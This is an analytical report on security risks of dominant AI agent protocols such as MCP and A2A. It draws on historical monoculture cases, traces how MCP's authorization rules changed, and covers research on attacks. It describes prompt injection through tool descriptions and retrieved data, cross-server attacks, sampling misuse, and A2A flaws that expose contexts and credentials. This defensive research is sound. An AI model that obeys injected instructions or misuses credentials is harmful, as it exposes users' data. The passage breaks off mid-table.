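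The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, far below the 40% threshold in the simulations Geer cited, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to study 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759 (34%). They identified 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 related directly to patient care, including access to medical scans and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. The internet scans can't prove that CrowdStrike caused each disruption or that a patient came to harm, but one set of hospital connections had 128 outages that day, compared with about six on a normal day.

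The danger therefore depends more on a product's share within each essential service than on its share of all computers. This is a reason to cap market share separately in each critical industry, as Geer and colleagues proposed in 2003 with a 50% limit. An agent host with few users overall could still be dangerous if most hospitals chose it.

These organizations shared a product and its update channel. Mac and Linux computers running Falcon were unaffected, so diversity of operating systems limited the damage. CrowdStrike's main remedy, though, was to stagger its updates, so that each file now goes to a small group first and moves on to larger groups after the company has watched for crashes. Customers also gained more control over when these files arrive, which they previously had only for new versions of the program.

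Staged updates delay fixes for some users. If attackers start looking for a flaw within 22 hours, as they did with Heartbleed, a week-long rollout leaves the last group exposed for most of that week. A first stage of an hour or two would have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's error, since machines crashed soon after receiving the file, but less obvious errors would take longer to catch.

### Browser warnings and encrypted web traffic

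A good standard can go unused for a long time. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but when Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites 20 years later, only 45% supported it. On the others, anyone on the same network could read or alter what a visitor saw. Site owners had to obtain certificates and change their systems, while the risk fell mostly on their visitors.

Browser companies had the power to change this. In 2016 Google announced that its Chrome browser would eventually label every page without HTTPS "not secure." The label gave site owners a reason to act because their customers could see it. Chrome first labeled pages that collected passwords or credit card numbers, then pages where users typed in any data, and finally, in July 2018, all unencrypted pages. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* reports that over those two years the protected share of Chrome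 traffic on Android rose from 42% to 76%, and the number of top 100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83.

Outreach and better tools for developers also contributed, according to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues), and a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt had begun issuing free certificates automatically. In 2015, a White House policy required HTTPS on federal websites, and 18F (2017), a federal technology office, found that by January 2017 the government had overtaken the private sector in HTTPS adoption. None of these sources separates the effect of pressure from the effect of lower costs, but pressure probably worked better because compliance had become cheap.

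*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome was using HTTPS for 95–99% of page visits by around 2020, up from 30–45% in 2015. Progress then largely stopped. Much of the remaining traffic without HTTPS came from devices on home and office networks, such as routers, and the rules made it hard for these to comply. A certificate authority, which issues the certificates HTTPS needs, has to check who owns an address, but millions of networks use the same local addresses and nobody owns them. Excluding local sites raises the HTTPS share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%. Many MCP servers also run on a user's own computer or inside a company, so a rule written for public servers may be hard for them to follow too.

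Other laggards had never paid attention. Some sites used an unencrypted connection only for an instant before redirecting the visitor to HTTPS, so no label appeared. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public site without encryption. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that the old label often went unnoticed and appeared only after the user's data had been exposed. The stricter default came ten years after Google announced the label. Google could introduce it without annoying everyone because few insecure sites remained. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

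### Certificate Transparency

HTTPS had its own central weakness. Browsers trust a list of certificate authorities, and most of these can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 one authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran. A careless authority could put a site at risk even if the site's own authority was careful. A registry that many agents trust could create a similar problem.

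Certificate Transparency, standardized in 2013, makes such certificates easier to discover, though it does not prevent authorities from issuing them. Authorities submit each certificate to public logs, whose operators can add entries but not change or remove them. The log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and the browser checks for this promise before it trusts the site, which makes a bad certificate hard to use in secret. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

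Stark, Sleevi and colleagues describe in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* how Chrome enforced Certificate Transparency in stages. From early 2015, Chrome stopped showing a company's name beside the web address unless the company's certificate was in the logs. From June 2016, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, it required logging for all new certificates from Symantec, one of the authorities that had issued certificates improperly. Chrome then required logging for every certificate issued after April 30, 2018, and that July, seven years after the Iranian attack, it began blocking sites that did not comply. By then over 60% of HTTPS traffic supported the system, and few users saw errors.

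Stark and colleagues attribute this success partly to who had to do the work. A small number of certificate authorities could make the change for most of the web, and site owners usually had to do nothing. A few SDKs and large hosts could do the same for agents. But the researchers doubt that the system would have spread if only smaller companies had backed it. They also found that people who saw an error often clicked past it or switched browsers, so strict enforcement works only while errors are rare and the alternatives are no more lenient.

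Chrome's rules also built some diversity into the single standard. A certificate needed promises from at least two logs, one run by Google and one by somebody else. Because Chrome required both instead of accepting either one, an attacker would have to compromise both logs to hide a certificate. Sites could also keep working if Chrome stopped trusting one log.

A recent failure shows both the danger of shared trust and the advantage of central control. On October 17, 2026, a researcher told Google about eight certificates belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that the software that generated their private keys had used too little randomness, so anyone could work out the keys and forge a certificate for any website. Within three days, Google had blocked the keys in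 Chrome through a list that the browser downloads in the background, so users did not have to update or restart anything. *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other companies were blocking them too. After Heartbleed, by contrast, thousands of administrators had to act separately, and many never did.

Central control has also made planned changes faster. On December 3, 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use a cryptographic method called P-256 from March 15, 2027. Sites that depend on such a key have a little over three months to replace their certificates before visitors see a full-page warning. Google could impose a bad decision just as quickly, and website owners have no vote on what Chrome trusts.

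### Email authentication after 2024

Email originally had no way to check that a message came from the address it displayed. Engineers added three standards to fix this. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, list the servers allowed to send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), first published in 2012, checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible sender address. It also lets the domain owner ask receiving servers to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails this check.

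For years adoption was mostly voluntary, and many senders did not set up authentication. It mainly protects other people from forged messages, so senders had little incentive to use it, as had been the case with HTTPS. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use all three standards from February 2024. Google applied this to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. It first returned temporary errors for a small share of noncompliant mail, then began rejecting some of it in April 2024. Marketers complied because they needed access to Gmail. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in May 2025, and Google tightened its enforcement that November.

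Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% (265 billion) fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. An earlier, weaker rule requiring some form of authentication had already cut such messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). The stricter requirement came twelve years after DMARC was published and had a large effect within months.

These are Google's own figures, and they measure compliance rather than fraud. The rules allow a DMARC policy that takes no action against forged mail, so a company can comply and still be easy to impersonate at providers that follow its policy. A criminal can also register a new domain and authenticate mail from it. Authentication identifies the domain that sent a message but doesn't show whether the message is fraudulent, and a signed A2A agent card has the same limit.

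With both HTTPS and email, one widely used standard was necessary for the improvement but far from enough. The improvement came when a company that stood between slow adopters and their customers began to refuse or mark their traffic. In the agent economy, the makers of the largest hosts are best placed to do this, since a server that ChatGPT or Claude won't connect to loses many of its users. The safety gains from a dominant protocol therefore depend on a few companies being willing to turn away business.

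### DROWN and ALPACA

Supporting an old protocol alongside a new one can make the new one unsafe. SSL 2.0, a 1995 ancestor of TLS, had serious flaws, and its designers replaced it within about a year. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains internet standards, prohibited it in 2011, but many servers still accepted it. This seemed harmless because modern browsers never used it.

In March 2016, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues showed in *DROWN* that if a server accepted SSL 2.0, an attacker could use the old protocol's weaknesses to decrypt recorded connections that had used modern TLS. The two protocols shared the server's private key, so information leaked through SSL 2.0 helped to break TLS. Decrypting one connection took under eight hours and cost $440 in rented computing.

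The researchers found that 33% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, but only about half of those accepted SSL 2.0 themselves. The rest shared a key with another machine that did, often a mail server. A forgotten machine elsewhere in a company could therefore expose a perfectly configured website. Visitors could not protect themselves, because their browsers already used only the sound protocol.

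DROWN was worse than the worked example, in which agents support all four protocols, because it put people at risk from a protocol that only the other side supported.

The ALPACA attack, which Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues published in 2021, works even without an obsolete protocol. TLS certificates verify a server's name but not the service it provides, and organizations often use one certificate for their web, mail and file-transfer servers. An attacker who controlled the network could send a browser's traffic to one of the other servers, and the browser would accept it as the website. This confusion could expose login data or let the attacker run code in the user's browser session. The researchers found 1.4 million web servers for which such confusion was possible, including 114,000 that an attacker could exploit through a known weak server. The study measured exposure and did not report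 victims.

Each service could follow its own specification and still contribute to the vulnerability. The main remedy was to use an existing TLS extension to have both sides state which protocol they expected, and to refuse connections that did not match. For DROWN, administrators had to turn off SSL 2.0 everywhere and stop sharing keys with machines that accepted it.

Both attacks depended on a shared credential, so they don't show that having several protocols is always dangerous. Separate keys would have kept an attack on one protocol from affecting the other. The practical danger comes during transitions, when developers keep an old version running for customers who have not upgraded. An A2A agent that accepts only version 1.0 loses some customers, but it can't be attacked through version 0.3. Attacks that cross between agent protocols raise the similar question of whether the protocols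 share access tokens or rely on the same trust between agents.

### Ethereum's independent clients

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, has one specification and deliberately maintains several independent programs that implement it. Participants called validators deposit the currency ether and vote on which transactions to add to a shared record. Each validator runs two programs, called clients, one for voting and one for processing transactions. Separate teams have written at least five clients of each kind, in several programming languages.

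The voting rules make it possible to say exactly how much diversity is enough. A block of transactions becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, when validators holding two thirds of the deposited ether have voted for it. Suppose a client used by a share *s* of validators fails:

- If *s* is below one third, the others still have the required two thirds, and blocks continue to become final.
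- If *s* is between one third and two thirds, no block can become final until the client recovers or the network gradually reduces the failed validators' deposits.
- If *s* is above two thirds and the client wrongly accepts an invalid block, it can make that block final by itself, and the validators with correct software end up on the losing side.

On December 4, 2025, shortly after a network upgrade, a flaw in the voting client Prysm overloaded the machines running it. Participation fell to about 75% of validators. Over roughly four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 opportunities to add a block, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards, according to Prysm's developers. Blocks still became final and users could still make payments, but participation was only about eight percentage points above the two-thirds needed for finality. The developers acknowledged that the network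 would have lost finality if more than a third of validators had been using Prysm.

Independent programs can also fail together. In May 2023, processing old votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Finality stopped for about 25 minutes one day and for more than an hour the next. A third client, Lighthouse, handled the votes differently and kept working, which helped the network recover. In February 2025, on a test network called Holesky, three transaction clients that together had most of the users had the same wrong address in their settings. They accepted an invalid block that the less popular clients rejected, and finality took about two weeks to return. No real money was at stake, but this was a mild form of the worst of the three possibilities, because the majority was wrong and its size made the error harder to reverse.

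Ethereum's validators did not stay spread across different clients on their own. In early 2024, by some estimates, more than 80% of them used Geth, well above the two-thirds danger threshold. That January, a bug in a smaller client, Nethermind, took about 8% of validators offline with little effect on the network, and people began asking what a similar bug in Geth would do. Under public pressure, large operators including Coinbase added a second client.

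Ethereum also gives validators a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. Some of its penalties grow when many validators break the rules at once, and offline validators lose more if the network cannot reach finality. Validators who choose a popular client therefore bear part of the risk they create for everyone else, whereas companies choosing an MCP SDK have no similar incentive.

The arrangement keeps everyone compatible and limits the damage from implementation flaws, so it is the closest precedent for a dominant agent protocol with varied software. But it takes more work, since several teams must build and test every upgrade, and it does not protect against a flaw in the specification.

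### Limits of the comparison

Each case has a rough equivalent among the layers that agents can share.

| Case | What people shared | Closest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | A code library | An SDK for MCP or A2A |
| CrowdStrike | A product and its update channel | A popular host or gateway |
| HTTPS and Certificate Transparency | A specification that browsers enforced | Rules that large hosts impose on servers |
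| Email authentication | Specifications that mailbox providers enforced | Identity checks that large platforms require |
| DROWN and ALPACA | Keys or certificates used with several protocols | Credentials accepted over two protocols or versions |
| Ethereum | A specification, with independent software | Independently written MCP software |

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong or unusually well, so they show what can happen but not how often. Nobody wrote a study of the libraries that most websites shared for 20 years without a disaster, or of the standards that a powerful company tried to enforce and then abandoned. Six cases can't settle whether sameness does more harm than good, but they are better evidence about mechanisms, such as how some machines stay unpatched long after a fix is available.

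A more basic difference is that agents act on natural language. TLS, Falcon and Ethereum process data in strict formats, so a program can decide whether a certificate has a valid signature or a block follows the rules. No comparable test exists for whether a tool's description is honest or contains an attacker's instruction. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a check on one number, but prompt injection has no such fix. Hosts could require every server to sign and log its tool descriptions, as Chrome did with certificates. This would help investigators trace a malicious description, but a model could still follow it.

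The comparison with Ethereum weakens for the same reason. Its clients can check one another because the specification allows only one correct answer for each block. Two agents that read the same email may reasonably do different things, so disagreement between them does not reveal which one an attacker has manipulated.

Email is the closest precedent because it carries natural language that can persuade its reader to do something harmful. Before AI agents, that reader was a person, who might hesitate over a strange request and could read only so many messages a day. Authentication made it harder to impersonate a bank but did not stop fraudulent messages from authenticated domains. The older cases are therefore a better guide to how agent protocols might fail through faults in libraries, updates, credentials and registries than to how a model will respond to the text it receives.

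## What the protocol texts require for consent, logging and authorization

A safety feature added to a dominant protocol reaches every agent only if the specification requires it and developers comply. Over MCP's five versions since November 2024, its authorization rules have grown from nothing into a detailed framework, while its rules on consent and logging have changed much less.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

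MCP and A2A both follow the Internet standards convention of using a few capitalized words to show how binding a rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and software that ignores it does not conform. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, which a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL mark a free choice.

In the first version of MCP, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), words such as "must" and "should" carry their special meaning only in capitals. This matters for consent because the security principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" uses a lower-case "must." The only capitalized keyword in that part of the text is a SHOULD, which introduces a list of good practices such as building consent and authorization into applications. The same sentence states that "MCP itself cannot enforce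 these security principles at the protocol level." The front page of the November 2025 version still contained this statement.

Even a rule marked MUST depends on someone checking compliance, and developers can release an MCP server without passing an inspection. Since July 2026, however, a new rule can't become final until the project's public test suite includes a matching test, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate. The maintainers score the official SDKs against the same suite. This should catch errors in the SDKs, but a developer can still use a correct SDK carelessly, and finding out how many servers follow the rules requires measurement.

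### Authorization from 2024 to 2026

The November 5, 2024 version had no authorization framework. Each developer decided whether and how to check who was calling.

The Model Context Protocol changelog for March 26, 2025 lists the protocol's first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1. The framework gave remote servers a common way to make users sign in and to check the resulting token. It addressed the simplest attack, in which a stranger finds a server's address and uses its tools.

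The June 18, 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dealt with misused tokens. Anyone who holds a token can use it, so if a client gave a malicious server a token that other servers also accepted, the operator could use it to reach the user's data on those other servers. Clients now MUST name the server for which they want a token, and servers MUST reject tokens meant for any other server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) gives the purpose as preventing malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The same version made checking tokens the job of the MCP server and issuing them the job of an authorization server, which may belong to another company. Each MCP server has to publish a file that identifies its authorization server. Before that, clients could fall back on default web addresses, as the identity company Descope notes.

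Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that this protection works only when a third party, the authorization server, can tie a token to one destination. The document also forbids an MCP server to pass a user's token on to another service; the server has to obtain a separate one. A related rule covers the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker gets a program with legitimate access to use it on the attacker's behalf. MCP servers that connect many clients to an outside service under a single identity MUST ask for the user's consent for each newly registered client, so that approval of one client doesn't silently cover an attacker's.

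The version of November 25, 2025 improved how an authorization server learns which application is asking for access. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, a program registered itself and described itself as it liked. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog now recommends the Client ID Metadata Document. With this method, the client's identifier is a web address where the authorization server reads the client's description, so an impostor would need control of that address. The method works less well for programs on a user's own computer, where one program can still pose as another. The November version also lets a server request access as tasks need it, rather than all at once, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen token.

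One MCP client may use dozens of authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who runs one of them tries to get the client to send the attacker a sign-in code issued by a legitimate server. The version of July 28, 2026 addressed this attack. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check that the authorization server named in a response is the one they expected. Clients also MUST NOT reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

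The July fix is incomplete. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends (SHOULD) that authorization servers include their name in the response. If an honest server leaves it out, the client may have nothing to compare, and the rules then let it proceed. The maintainers expect to make this a requirement (MUST) in a future version.

This history supports the case for a dominant protocol, because the maintainers corrected the authorization rules four times in 20 months and the main SDKs adopted the last correction at once. But it also shows how much insecure software a popular protocol can spread before its rules are fixed. According to Descope, none of the six authorization changes in July introduced a new security idea. The standard behind the June 2025 fix dates from 2020, four years before MCP. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*,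 warns that servers built in MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since abandoned.

Authorization also remains optional. It was OPTIONAL when the March 2025 text introduced it (Model Context Protocol (2025)), and it still was in the November 2025 text (Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025)) and the July 2026 version. Remote servers that support authorization SHOULD follow the framework. Local servers that exchange messages directly with a program on the same computer SHOULD NOT, and instead take credentials from their environment. Most of the MUSTs therefore apply only if a developer chooses to support authorization. That choice makes sense for a public weather server, but it also allows a developer to leave authorization out of a server that holds medical records.

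### Twelve months' notice

The July 2026 release also set rules for retiring features. Under Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, every feature is Active, Deprecated or Removed. Deprecating a feature requires a written proposal that gives reasons and, where developers need one, a path to a replacement that is already active. The feature then stays in the specification for at least twelve months, and removing it requires another proposal. The API company Zuplo notes that the minimum falls to 90 days when security is the reason. The maintainers have not yet removed anything under the policy, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) registry of deprecated features.

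Dynamic Client Registration is now deprecated. It will remain available until at least July 28, 2027, unless the maintainers use the security exception. A year gives companies time to test their upgrades, but it also keeps a weaker method available for much longer than Chrome is allowing for P-256 keys.

The policy covers features of the specification and doesn't switch off old versions, so two products that both still support the November 2025 version can keep using it without following the July rules. DROWN exploited similar continued support for an old version, together with a shared key. A client that keeps separate credentials for each authorization server, as the July version requires, removes one way for a weakness to spread.

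### Whether enforcement has moved to developers

The largest change in the July version of MCP was the removal of sessions, which the maintainers made after a ten-week test period, without giving twelve months' notice. Previously, a server could give a client a session identifier, which the client attached to every later message. Each request now carries all the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that has to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls.

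*The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, of the security company Akamai) argues that such changes move security decisions from the protocol to server developers. If handles are predictable and a server doesn't check who is using them, an attacker could reach another customer's data. The Model Context Protocol page on tools advises servers to check the caller's permission each time a handle arrives, but it marks this advice as non-normative, which is weaker than a SHOULD. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) adds that a handle is text in the model's conversation, so prompt injection could expose it. Session identifiers stayed in the message headers, where the model couldn't see them. The maintainers consider the visibility of handles an advantage because the model can carry them from one tool to another.

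Zavodchik and colleagues are right about handles but overstate what the protocol used to enforce. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) observed that MCP did not define how to link a session to an identity and left this to developers, so developers already had to do the work that Zavodchik and colleagues describe as new. The article also lists risks that the July version removes, including stolen session identifiers. But it overstates the new requirements when it says that this version forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1, since authorization is still optional. Akamai sells protection for MCP systems, and the article appeared before the final version.

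In Descope's view, however, the July authorization rules take judgment calls away from individual developers. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) describes decisions shifting from application teams to the platform teams that run a company's shared infrastructure. For example, a platform team that wants to limit how many database queries each customer can make per minute can now apply that limit to every server through a gateway, which uses the tool name in the message header.

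Even this central control depends partly on the servers behind it. If a message's header names one tool and its body another, the gateway may approve a different call from the one the server carries out. The July version requires servers to reject such messages, so a gateway that reads only headers relies on every server to do so, including the badly written ones it was supposed to compensate for. A cautious company would have its gateway compare the header and body itself, which gives up some of the convenience.

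### Consent

A user's approval through OAuth covers a kind of access, such as sending email from a work account. It doesn't determine whether the agent should send a particular email to a given person, so approving individual actions is up to the host.

MCP has given hosts better information for such decisions. In March 2025 the maintainers added labels that let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A host that trusts the server could use them to skip prompts for harmless actions and ask only about risky ones. In June 2025 they added elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question in the middle of a task, such as whether to delete three files. In the November 2025 version they asked for explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server, as Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) reports. Consent is important here because a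 local server is a program running on the user's own machine.

The July 2026 version turned one recommendation about consent into a requirement. A server may now prompt the user only while it is handling a request from that user's client. This prevents a compromised server from sending misleading prompts at other times, though it can still send one during a request.

The central rule remains a recommendation. There SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and clients SHOULD show users what they are about to send and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. The specification doesn't require any particular way of involving the user. A host that runs every tool without asking can therefore conform to MCP if its developers have a good reason, such as that the agent works overnight when nobody is available to respond.

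Changing SHOULD to MUST would achieve less than it seems, because a server can't verify that a person approved the request it receives. The host would set any field marking the request as approved, and the server would have to trust it. The server can request confirmation from the user, but the answer normally comes back through the client that sent the request. Since November 2025, a server can instead send the user to a web page, so the answer bypasses the client. This gives the server better evidence that a person agreed, but it interrupts the user again and still can't show that they understood the question.

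### Logging

Since its first version, MCP has had a feature called Logging, which let a server send the client messages about its own activity, mainly to help developers find errors. It was never an audit log, since the server chose what to report and a malicious one could leave out anything incriminating. The July 2026 version deprecated the feature in favor of ordinary error output for local servers and OpenTelemetry, a widely used monitoring standard, for structured records.

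The July text's one recommendation for audits is that clients SHOULD log tool usage. It doesn't specify what a record should contain or how long to keep it. Clients SHOULD also identify themselves in every request, but they supply their own names, so a log of these names shows only who the callers claimed to be.

The release did standardize the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a label that can follow one tool call from the host through the server to any other service the server uses. Investigators can use the identifier to match different companies' records of the same call. This works only if those records exist, and a dishonest server operator can choose not to keep any.

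Central logging through a gateway is one of the better arguments for a dominant protocol. Companies have begun to offer such controls. TechInformed reports that Google Cloud's MCP servers come with access controls and audit logs. An official extension described on the Model Context Protocol blog lets a company use its existing sign-in system to decide centrally which servers its employees can reach. MCP makes these controls easier to build, but they are features of particular products or optional additions to the protocol, so a customer can't assume that a product has them just because it supports MCP.

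### The gaps that the NSA identified

In May 2026, the NSA warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. Three of the gaps it described concern authorization, consent and logging. The July version of MCP left most of each gap open.

| Gap identified in May 2026 | Rule in the July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Authorization is optional, and many implementations do not authenticate callers at all | Authorization is still OPTIONAL |
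| A server that the user has approved can often change its capabilities without fresh approval | Servers SHOULD announce changes to their tool list to clients that subscribe; no rule on tools requires fresh approval |
| Developers decide what to log for audits, and many log little or nothing | Clients SHOULD log tool use; trace identifiers have standard names |

The second gap undermines consent even in a careful host. A user may read a tool's description, approve the tool, and never look at the description again. In one demonstration that the NSA cites, researchers built a server that looked harmless at installation but changed its instructions after its second use to try to obtain the user's WhatsApp messages. A rule that servers announce changes gives little protection here, because an attacker would not announce them.

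A host can close part of this gap without the server's cooperation by keeping a copy of each tool description the user approved and asking for approval again if the text changes. But a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description, and comparing descriptions won't detect that.

The NSA also found that MCP implementations vary widely in how they interpret messages, and concluded that security depended on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees." Even if developers converge on one protocol, security teams still have to examine products one by one, because optional rules allow conforming products to have quite different protections. Those products would also share any flaw in the rules themselves.

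### Flaws that remain when everyone obeys

A2ABreak, a system Lotfi and colleagues published in September 2026, provides the clearest evidence of such flaws, though in A2A instead of MCP. It uses language models to turn the A2A specification's prose into 929 formal statements, and checks each one against the original text. Of these, 283 describe the states an exchange between agents can be in, such as working or waiting for input, or how the exchange moves between states. A2ABreak removes duplicates and combines the rest into one model with 37 states and 76 transitions. It then searches this model for ways to defeat one of the specification's security goals without breaking any of its rules. People review the results between stages.

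The search assumes full compliance, optional safeguards included, so stricter compliance would not remove the flaws it finds.

Five runs produced 17 candidate vulnerabilities, and A2ABreak's automated checks rejected one. The paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, identified one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Of the 15 distinct candidates they reviewed, 11 were real, a precision of 73.3%. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks, all nine it proposed failed the same automated checks.

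The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. This figure implies that A2ABreak missed nothing, but the researchers could compare its results only with flaws it had proposed itself, and A2A may well contain others. In a test on 14 older protocols whose state models were already known, A2ABreak recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so it probably overlooked some paths through A2A too. One run cost about $41, so attackers, who can read the same public specification, could afford a similar search.

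Two of the 11 vulnerabilities, a delegation loop and a missing time limit, can only leave tasks stuck. The two that the researchers considered most severe can expose private data or credentials.

One of these flaws lets a client add tasks to another client's conversation, which A2A calls a context. The specification assigns an owner to each task but not to each context. The agent may reveal earlier approvals or business data from the victim's conversation to the attacker, and what the attacker added can distort the agent's later answers to the victim. The attacker must first learn the context's identifier, so the risk is lower if identifiers are hard to guess and kept private. Lotfi and colleagues propose giving every context an owner and requiring agents to refuse anyone the owner has not authorized.

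The other flaw appears when agents delegate work along a chain, because each agent can identify only its immediate caller. Suppose the restaurant's manager agent orders from a supplier's agent, which hires a delivery company's agent, and the delivery agent needs access to the restaurant's account with another service. Its request travels back along the chain with no record of who made it. To the restaurant owner, the request seems to come from the manager agent, and neither the owner nor the service that issues the credentials can tell which company wants access. A dishonest agent in the middle of the chain could keep the credentials and reuse them later. The proposed remedy is to pass along with the task a signed record of the original user and every agent in the chain.

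The researchers also built mathematical models of both flaws that included A2A's existing protections. Automated checkers found a violation in each model, but none after the researchers added the proposed remedy. This is strong evidence that the rules are incomplete, although it doesn't show that anyone has exploited the flaws.

Lotfi and colleagues reported these two flaws and their proposed fixes to A2A's maintainers. When they published the paper, they were working with the project's Technical Steering Committee on changes to the specification, but they gave no date for a corrected version.

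### What a protocol can enforce

A protocol can enforce a rule when someone other than the rule-breaker can check a message and reject it. An MCP server can reject a token meant for another server, and a client can reject a sign-in response from the wrong authorization server. An A2A agent could reject a request to enter someone else's context. Careless developers then quickly find out that their software doesn't work, as bulk senders did when Gmail began rejecting their mail. A dominant protocol makes such checks more valuable because they work between any two products. With several protocols, the record of who delegated a task would also have to be preserved each time the task moved from one protocol to another.

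Only the host can ensure that a person has seen and approved an action. Because only the host sees the whole session, it alone can detect a dangerous combination of tools or keep a complete record. MCP could require all this, but no server could verify that a host had complied, so checking would fall to customers, auditors and public tests. A few companies make the most popular hosts, so their decisions about when to ask for approval and what to record probably affect more users than the wording of the specification. Researchers have proposed moving more checks into MCP itself, for example through the AttestMCP extension.

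Specification flaws are the strictest form of monoculture. Independently written software protected some websites from Heartbleed, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the rules that all the software follows. Before July 2026, a client could follow every MCP rule and still be vulnerable to a mix-up attack. Fixing a specification also takes longer than an ordinary patch, because the maintainers first have to agree on new text, and sometimes both ends of a connection have to upgrade before either is safe.

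The A2A specification lets agents accept a context identifier from a client but doesn't seem to require them to, so a developer could go beyond the specification today by adding an ownership check. The loss of identity along a chain is harder to fix, because the missing information has to come from other companies' agents. Until the specification changes, a company can protect itself only by making private arrangements with its partners or refusing to pass credentials along such chains. Switching to a rival protocol would help only if that protocol didn't have the same omission.

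## Controlled experiments on protocols and on diversity

Experiments can show how much difference a protocol makes, for example by giving an agent the same tools with and without MCP. They can also test whether separately written software fails independently.

### The same tools with and without MCP

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios against agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from two established collections of attacks on agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137 to test features specific to MCP. The agents had tools for files, code repositories, databases and a messaging service. They reached these tools through MCP servers in one condition and called the same functions directly in the other, with the same malicious text, prompting strategy and network delay in both.

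| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data that the agent retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulation of a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Misuse of sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | Not applicable |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

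Sampling is an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. A malicious server could present its own request as the user's, and none of the three hosts that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed users the difference.

The gap was largest when an attacker who controlled one server tried to affect the use of another. Attacks from a malicious server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the agent's only server, and 78.3% of the time when the agent also had four benign ones. Maloyan and Namiot attribute this to MCP's lack of defined boundaries between servers. This is probably only part of the explanation, because an agent that calls functions directly usually puts all their results into one conversation too. The experiment compared MCP as a whole with direct calls, so it can't show which part of MCP's design causes the difference.

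The paper's abstract reports that MCP raises attack success by "23–41%," which does not match the paper's own table. The gaps in the table run from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, and the relative increases run from 53% to 211%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that uses the same data, correctly gives the range as 16.6–41.6 points. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) repeats the abstract's figure.

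The results are also old for this field. All three models date from 2024, as does the version of the specification that Maloyan and Namiot analyzed, which had no authorization framework. Some newer models resist attacks of this kind far better, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current products. The comparison between the two conditions may be a better guide, but confirming that would require repeating the experiment.

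### Isolation and the AttestMCP extension

MCP lets an agent take information from one server and use it with another. Users often want this, as when an agent reads a settings file and then queries the database that the file describes. Maloyan and Namiot measured how restricting this flow at the host affects both ordinary tasks and attacks that spread between servers.

| Flow of data between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
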